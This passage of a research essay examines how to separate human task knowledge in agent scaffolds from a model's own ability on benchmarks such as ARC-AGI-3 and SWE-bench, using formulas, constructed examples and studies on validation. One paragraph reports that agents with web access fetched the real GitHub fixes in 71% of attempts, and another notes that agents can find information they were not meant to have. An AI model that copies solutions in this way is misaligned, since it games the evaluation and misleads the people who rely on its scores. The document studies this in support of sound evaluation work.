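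$$\Phi(K,R_1)-\Phi(0,R_0)=\big[\Phi(0,R_1)-\Phi(0,R_0)\big]+\big[\Phi(K,R_1)-\Phi(0,R_1)\big]$$

Suppose the generic scaffold scores 20%, the same scaffold with the better resources scores 45%, and the specialised scaffold scores 55%. Resources then account for 25 points of the 35-point gain, and at most the remaining 10 are evidence of task knowledge.

A comparison of two scaffolds should give both the better memory of the two. A scaffold sends its prompt to the model again on every turn, so a written hint also works as a memory. A note that red cells are walls saves the model from rediscovering this repeatedly if the scaffold discards reasoning, but saves only one discovery if the scaffold keeps it. Comparing two scaffolds with poor memory would therefore exaggerate the value of the hint.

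In practice, the evaluator would do the following:

1. Offer the same tools and block outside access to solutions.
2. Use one memory method in both scaffolds. If providers have their own methods, test those as well and label the results.
3. Raise the limits on time and tokens until the scores level off, and publish the score at each limit.
4. Guarantee each task enough machine memory and set a separate, higher ceiling. Anthropic suggests choosing the two so that scores at either level differ by no more than chance.
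5. Run the unchanged system again to see how much its score moves by itself.
6. Add the task-specific content and measure what changes.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) shows why the first and fifth steps matter. Liu and Han ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and took the agents offline. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as running the same system again.

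On a larger set of 447 tasks, which gave a tighter estimate, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points averaged over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Many scaffold comparisons use 45 tasks or fewer, and Liu and Han calculate that an evaluator with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

The score difference that remains after equalising resources may come from something other than task knowledge. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set. Liu and Han connect the gap with replies that hit the limit on output length, which OpenCode doesn't continue. An evaluator who matched everything else could easily have credited those points to better instructions in the other scaffolds. Liu and Han also cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% through a minimal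 connection to the benchmark and 73.4% through a complete one. The sixth step should therefore change only the task-specific content, and the evaluator should also read some of the failed runs.

The design also needs tasks that leave room for improvement. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%. Adding task knowledge could hardly raise those scores, even if it helped a weaker model a lot.

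### Somebody chose the memory

People decided that OpenAI's models should summarise long histories and trained them to do so. Astra's score in the adapter depends on this human work, but the work doesn't count as task knowledge, because nobody has to repeat it for the next game. In the accounting of Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, it is part of the work of building the system, which developers do once.

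Memory can carry task knowledge if someone designs it around the task. For example, a notebook with headings for walls, keys and guards gives the model information about what kind of game to expect, which a blank notebook does not. The instruction in Karten's Continual Harness to review notes after every completed level is less specific than those headings but not fully generic, because it fits tests that come in levels.

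Even a generic method can bring in a little task knowledge if people choose it by trying several on the benchmark. Picking one option from $n$ supplies at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so choosing the best of eight existing memory methods supplies at most 3 bits. OpenAI gained 25 points with two on–off settings, which allow four combinations and so supply at most 2 bits. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex and didn't need the games to select them.

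This limit doesn't cover a method that people developed while looking at the benchmark, because its design could contain much more than the final choice shows. The safest method is one that existed before the benchmark and stays the same on unrelated tests. Retained reasoning seems to meet the second condition at least partly. OpenAI mentions other public benchmarks on which its models scored poorly because a generic scaffold dropped their reasoning, but it doesn't name the benchmarks or give the scores.

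## Checking the measures against general agency

Matching memory, time and machines removes one source of error, but it doesn't show that the resulting number reflects general agency. To show that, the measure has to predict how well systems do on new tasks that nobody prepared them for. If one system's success is mostly its engineers' work by this measure and another's is mostly its own, the second system should do better on those tasks.

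### What a validation study would need

A low human contribution doesn't by itself show that a model is capable. A weak model in a bare scaffold has no human task knowledge to draw on, and it fails at nearly everything. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), models wrote complete scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 without human edits, then played through them. The 27 lines of scaffolds scored from zero to near the ceiling. People had supplied almost no task knowledge to any of them, so differences in human contribution can't explain that range.

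The useful comparison is therefore between systems that score about the same on a familiar test. For each system $s$, let $X_s$ be its score on that test, $K_s$ its measured human contribution and $Y_s$ its score on new, unrelated tasks:

$$Y_s = \alpha + \beta X_s - \gamma K_s + \varepsilon_s$$

If the measure is valid, $\gamma$ is positive, meaning that among systems with the same familiar score, those that had more help do worse on the new tasks. If $\gamma$ is close to zero, the measure adds nothing to what the familiar score already predicts.

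The evaluator has to calculate $K$ before anyone sees the new tasks, and the builders have to stop editing their scaffolds at the same point. The new tasks should be unpublished and differ from the old ones in both format and content. The evaluator would also need about 85 independent systems for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.3 between $K$ and $Y$ at a fixed familiar score. Harness-Bench, with ten models in seven scaffolds, had 70 systems, and they were far from independent.

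No published study appears to have run this test on any of the five measures. Transfer comes closest because it measures success on new tasks. But most transfer tests draw those tasks from the same benchmark, and it is not yet known whether their results predict success on less similar tasks.

One experiment suggests that a scaffold's performance on held-out tasks from one field may not predict its performance in other fields. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of automated scaffold search, all using Claude Opus 4.8 and the same starting scaffold. When the methods searched on a set of legal tasks, all of them did well on those tasks and about equally well on held-out legal tasks. Their results differed on three benchmarks of other professional work, where the four older methods kept little of their gain and several scored below the starting scaffold. An evaluator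 who had only the held-out legal tasks would have rated the five methods much the same.

Xia and colleagues' own method did best, and it also comes closest to testing the inventory described earlier. An AI critic reads each proposed edit and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other content specific to the benchmark, which is roughly what a person does when marking the items in a scaffold as generic or task-specific. Scaffolds from this search improved on all five outside benchmarks. In programming, the gain was 6.0 points on the search's own tasks and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified. The search also limited the number of edits per round, ignored gains within the noise and penalized extra computing, so the comparison with older methods doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

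A validation study could borrow its design from *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026). Its search uses five benchmarks at once, so an edit to the scaffold has to work for several kinds of task. Each scaffold is then tested on held-out tasks from those five benchmarks and on five other benchmarks not used in the first stage of the search.

### Predicting four outside benchmarks

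One estimate in this field has been tested against outside benchmarks, though it measures the model's strength rather than the human contribution. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* calculates a "model effect" for each model on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which is how strong the model appears after averaging over scaffolds and benchmarks. The study then checks whether ranking models by this effect agrees with their ranking on four benchmarks outside the leaderboard, and whether it agrees better than ranking them by plain mean score.

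The measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, which has nothing to do with the τ in the name τ-bench. It takes every pair of models and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and averages 0 for unrelated ones. τ²-bench, a customer-service test, has six models in common, which make 15 pairs. Ranking by the model effect puts 14 pairs in the same order as τ²-bench and one in the opposite order, so τ is 13/15, or 0.867. Ranking by the plain mean matches on ten pairs and differs on five, for a τ of 0.333.

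| Outside benchmark | Models in common | τ for plain mean (95% interval) | τ for model effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (function calling) | 7 | 0.429 (−0.282 to 0.836) | 0.714 (0.147 to 0.928) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 7 | 0.524 (−0.165 to 0.869) | 0.810 (0.361 to 0.954) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 20 | 0.565 (0.306 to 0.746) | 0.765 (0.595 to 0.870) |
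| τ²-bench Core (customer service) | 6 | 0.333 (−0.515 to 0.852) | 0.867 (0.383 to 0.977) |
| Average | | 0.463 | 0.789 |

An average τ of 0.789 means that about 89% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 73% for the plain mean. Two of the outside benchmarks overlap with tests on the leaderboard, so the study removed the overlapping test before each of those comparisons.

With so few models, a few pairs can change the results substantially. The improvement on BFCL, from 0.429 to 0.714, comes from three pairs out of 21. All four of the study's intervals for the difference between the two methods included zero, but dropping any single model never reversed the direction of the difference. A combined analysis of 52 observations gave 0.632 for the model effect and 0.430 for the plain mean, but those observations come from at most 40 different models, some of them counted on several SWE-bench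 leaderboards.

The model effect's advantage over a plain mean may also have little to do with scaffolds. Only nine of the leaderboard's 54 models ran on every benchmark, and a plain mean penalises a model that ran mostly on the hard ones. The model effect corrects for benchmark difficulty as well as for scaffolds. A stricter test would compare it with a mean that corrects only for benchmark difficulty.

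Even a decisive result would validate only an estimate of the model and leave measures of human input untested. Averaging over scaffolds is meant to remove whatever people put into each one, and the calculation doesn't record how much that was. The outside benchmarks are also fairly similar to the nine on the leaderboard, which already covers software repair and customer service. The study warns that a benchmark can be reliable without being valid.

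The same procedure would work for human contribution if the leaderboard had more scaffolds. Someone could then measure human contribution for every scaffold, add it to the prediction and see whether agreement with the outside benchmarks improves.

### Five scaffolds, every measure

Constructed examples can't validate a measure, but they can expose its mistakes, because the right answer is known from the start. Suppose that a model scores 20% on ten public games in a plain scaffold. The games belong to a series in which every game follows the same hidden rule. Someone makes one addition to the scaffold, and the score rises to 100%. The addition is one of these:

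1. A replay of a person's winning moves in the ten games, at about 2,000 bits per game.
2. A one-line hint that states the hidden rule. If the model would otherwise have had about a thousand equally plausible rules to choose from, the hint supplies 10 bits.
3. A setting that preserves the model's earlier reasoning.
4. A large set of general-purpose tools for searching, editing, running code and recovering from errors.
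5. An empty folder in which the model can write and run its own programs. By the end of play it holds 50 kilobytes of solvers for these games.

Suppose also that the model scores 20% on a set of unrelated tasks in the plain scaffold, and that any general support raises this to 80%. The gain is 60 points, compared with a gain of 80 points on the design games, so the transfer ratio is 60/80, or 0.75.

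| Addition | Human task knowledge, by the theoretical definition | Size of files | Loss in ablation, and spread against the plain scaffold | Transfer to new games in the series | Transfer to unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-key replay | Up to 20,000 bits | 2.5 kB | 80 points | 0 | 0 |
| One-line hint | 10 bits | Under 0.1 kB | 80 points | 1 | 0 |
| Memory setting | About 0 | About 0 | 80 points | 1 | 0.75 |
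| Generic toolset | About 0 | 500 kB | 80 points | 1 | 0.75 |
| Model-written tools | 0 | 0 at the start, 50 kB at the end | 80 points | 1 if the folder starts empty | 0.75 if the folder starts empty |

Ablation and score spread give the same result for all five additions, so they wrongly flag the memory setting, the toolset and the empty folder, which each account for 80 points but contain no human knowledge of the games. Real scaffolds have parts like this. *PRO-LONG* (2026) reports that its log of past play raised a basic coding agent's scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 15.7 to 21.0 points with three different models. The log also helped on NetHack, a dungeon game with quite different rules. An ablation on ARC-AGI-3 alone couldn't have distinguished the log from a page of good hints. Spread also misses any hint or replay that all the scaffolds share.

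File size wrongly flags the toolset, which is 200 times as large as the answer key. Marking the toolset's contents as generic corrects this, if the marking is accurate. File size also misses the hint, a single line that a reader could easily overlook. For the model-written tools, the result depends on when the evaluator measures the folder. It is empty at the start, but by the end it holds 20 times as much as the answer key, all of it specific to these games.

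The theoretical definition gives the correct amount of information in every row. But it makes the ten-bit hint look trivial beside the 20,000-bit addition, even though both raised the score equally. Pass's measure of saved effort would better show how heavily the system depended on the hint.

Testing transfer to new games in the series also misses the hint, because those games follow the same hidden rule. Only testing on unrelated tasks reveals that the hint is task knowledge. But this test can produce false alarms. If the unrelated tasks were short questions with one-step answers, the memory setting couldn't help, so its ratio would drop to 0 and it would look like an answer key. The unrelated tasks therefore have to be ones on which general support could help. The finished folder of solvers causes a similar problem. If the evaluator copies it to the unrelated tasks and doesn't let the model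 write anything new, the folder will be useless there, even though no person wrote any of it.

### Tools the model wrote

GPT-6 Astra's runs in the PRO-LONG scaffold are a real example of the fifth addition. The model wrote the solvers for the maze game with guards, as well as a program that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools because its human testers could not run code. That is sensible for comparing the model with people, but when measuring the human contribution, the solvers count as the model's own work.

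To be confident that the model deserves credit for a result, an evaluator needs to know what the scaffold contained at the start and where later files came from. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes a setup that makes this fairly easy. The agent's files persist throughout one game but don't carry over to the next, and the program that manages the run contains nothing about how to solve a game. The evaluator also needs to rule out copying, because a coding agent with broad access to its machine may find information it wasn't meant to have. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, audited his scaffold for such leaks and describes earlier versions that had them.

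People can still influence what the model writes. Rodionov's scaffold has no code, prompts or hints for any particular game, but it prescribes a method. The agent keeps a model of the game as a Python program, checks it against everything it has observed, simplifies it, and uses it to plan before acting. This method suits games with fixed rules and would be much less useful for negotiating a refund. The method contains knowledge about a family of tasks, which an evaluator would miss if they looked only for facts about single games.

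Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment removes most of that influence, because the model chooses the method too. Each model wrote a scaffold, saw how it performed on five development games and revised it twice. People still supplied the games' documentation and a standard coding scaffold to work in. On average, the two revisions raised the score by 8.42 points on the development games and by 2.80 on 20 held-out games (95% interval −1.44 to 7.35), a transfer ratio of about 0.33. The two sets of games were about equally hard before the revisions, with average scores of 26.13 and 24.54. No person edited or advised on the scaffolds between stages, so the low ratio reflects the models fitting their own work too closely to the five development games, rather than human contribution.

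Tycho, a scaffold that Lehmann and Vahdati built with a colleague, scores 100 on every public game with Claude Opus 5. In the experiment, the scaffolds that Opus 5 wrote for itself averaged 39.95 on 20 of those games. Lehmann and Vahdati caution that this 60-point difference doesn't isolate the human contribution. Tycho's builders used all the public games when choosing among versions. Tycho also keeps a complete record of play and calls the model roughly 600 to 1,060 times per game, while the scaffolds that Opus 5 wrote called it 14 to 18 times. Much of the difference could be due to general advice that fits in a sentence, such as to call the model more often.

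People can add less when the model is stronger. Scaffolds that GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself scored between 92.6 and 97.6, so even a perfect human engineer could improve on them by only a few points. Scores also depend on the model playing, not just on the scaffold. Scaffolds written by GPT-5.6 Sol didn't raise the scores of Terra and Luna, weaker models in the same family, and scaffolds written by Claude Sonnet stayed near zero even with Sol playing.

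### Knowledge absorbed by training

The opposite mistake is to credit the model with help that people have trained into its weights. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to train in such help. A developer has a model generate and solve tasks like those in a benchmark, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the successful reasoning, and repeats the cycle. This can produce millions of tasks, enough to cover the benchmark's format so densely that the model hardly needs to adapt to a new item.

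Suppose, in the constructed example, that a developer trains the model on thousands of games with the same hidden rule. The model then scores 100% in the plain scaffold. Removing the hint doesn't lower the score, the hint's share of the solution falls from 10 bits to zero, and the spread between scaffolds disappears. The human contribution is now zero by all of these measures, even though people did more preparation than before.

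Training can also move a scaffold's benefit into the model. *Harness-S* (2026) describes trying variants of a scaffold on tasks that the model fails in the original one, then training the model on their successes. The trained model keeps much of the variants' benefit when it runs in the original scaffold. An ablation of the scaffold after training can't remove that benefit, because it is now in the model.

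Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, provide the clearest numbers. They divided a scaffold into five parts: the system prompt, tool interface, observations, context management and workflow. They then wrote three versions of each, for $3^5 = 243$ possible scaffolds. Some versions gave the tools meaningless names or added tools that did nothing. Bai and colleagues trained models on 18 of the 243, chosen so that any two versions of different parts appeared together equally often. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same collection of office-style tasks in one scaffold only. These are the success rates of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on separate test tasks:

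| Training | Original scaffold | 18 unseen variants | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scaffold | 59.82% | 48.12% | 46.02% |
| 18 scaffolds | 59.63% | 58.60% | 49.62% |

Training in many scaffolds reduced the average drop in score on an unseen variant from 11.7 points to 1.0, while the score in the original scaffold barely changed. The smaller spread shows that the model depends less on the details of its scaffold, but not that people contributed less to its success. Both versions had practised on thousands of tasks resembling the test, and the spread doesn't measure that preparation.

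Training in the extra scaffolds mainly taught the model how to work with unfamiliar ones, a general skill but a limited one here. The better-trained model still lost 10 points when it moved to Claude Code. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) found a similar limit when training in a single scaffold. The model gained 13.5 points in that scaffold but only 3.3 and 4.6 in two others.

Step-by-step reasoning is the best-known case of a scaffold's benefit moving into a model. *ARC-AGI-3* traces it from DeepMind's external scaffold for GPT-3, through an internal OpenAI scaffold called Q\* and then Strawberry, to o1. For general agency, this differs from training on lookalike tasks. Step-by-step reasoning helps with a great many tasks without being retaught for each one, while practice on imitation grid games helps mainly with grid games.

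Training dates help somewhat in distinguishing a model's ability from its prior knowledge of the tasks. *Schema* (2026) reports that models whose training data ended before ARC-AGI-3's release score at most 30% in its basic official scaffold. A much higher score from a later model could reflect greater ability, exposure to the public games, or both. Private tasks that look unlike anything published are a better check, and *ARC-AGI-3* recommends that benchmark designers use them. They guard against task knowledge in both the weights and the scaffold, because that knowledge doesn't fit the new tasks.

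### Judging the system or the model

This movement from scaffold to weights is one reason to judge the whole system. An evaluator who excluded step-by-step prompting from tests of GPT-3 would have left out something that later counted as part of the model. Lehmann and Vahdati also treat the complete system as the thing to measure, because scaffolds can provide tools, lasting memory and coordination between calls, which changes to the weights alone do not.

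Lehmann and Vahdati argue that if an engineer has to study the failures and redesign the scaffold each time the task changes, it is the engineer's understanding that improves, "transferred into the system by hand". The case for judging the model is that it goes on to the next task unaided. Judging the whole system may give it credit for the work of an engineer who won't be there for the next task.

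The definition of general agency already excludes preparation for each task, so an evaluator can judge the whole system, provided that people stop working on it before the tasks arrive and the model can write anything afterwards. General tools, memory and programs that the model writes during the task then count in the system's favour, but notes about old tasks don't. If the system fails, though, the result doesn't show whether the model or the scaffold was at fault, so a claim about the model alone requires testing it in several scaffolds.

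The boundary of a system is harder to define when the system is supposed to improve itself. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, the models could keep an existing scaffold if a revision seemed unwise, but in 54 revisions they never did. Keeping whichever version had scored best on the development games would have raised the average held-out gain from 2.80 points to 4.53. The researchers came up with that rule themselves after seeing the held-out results.
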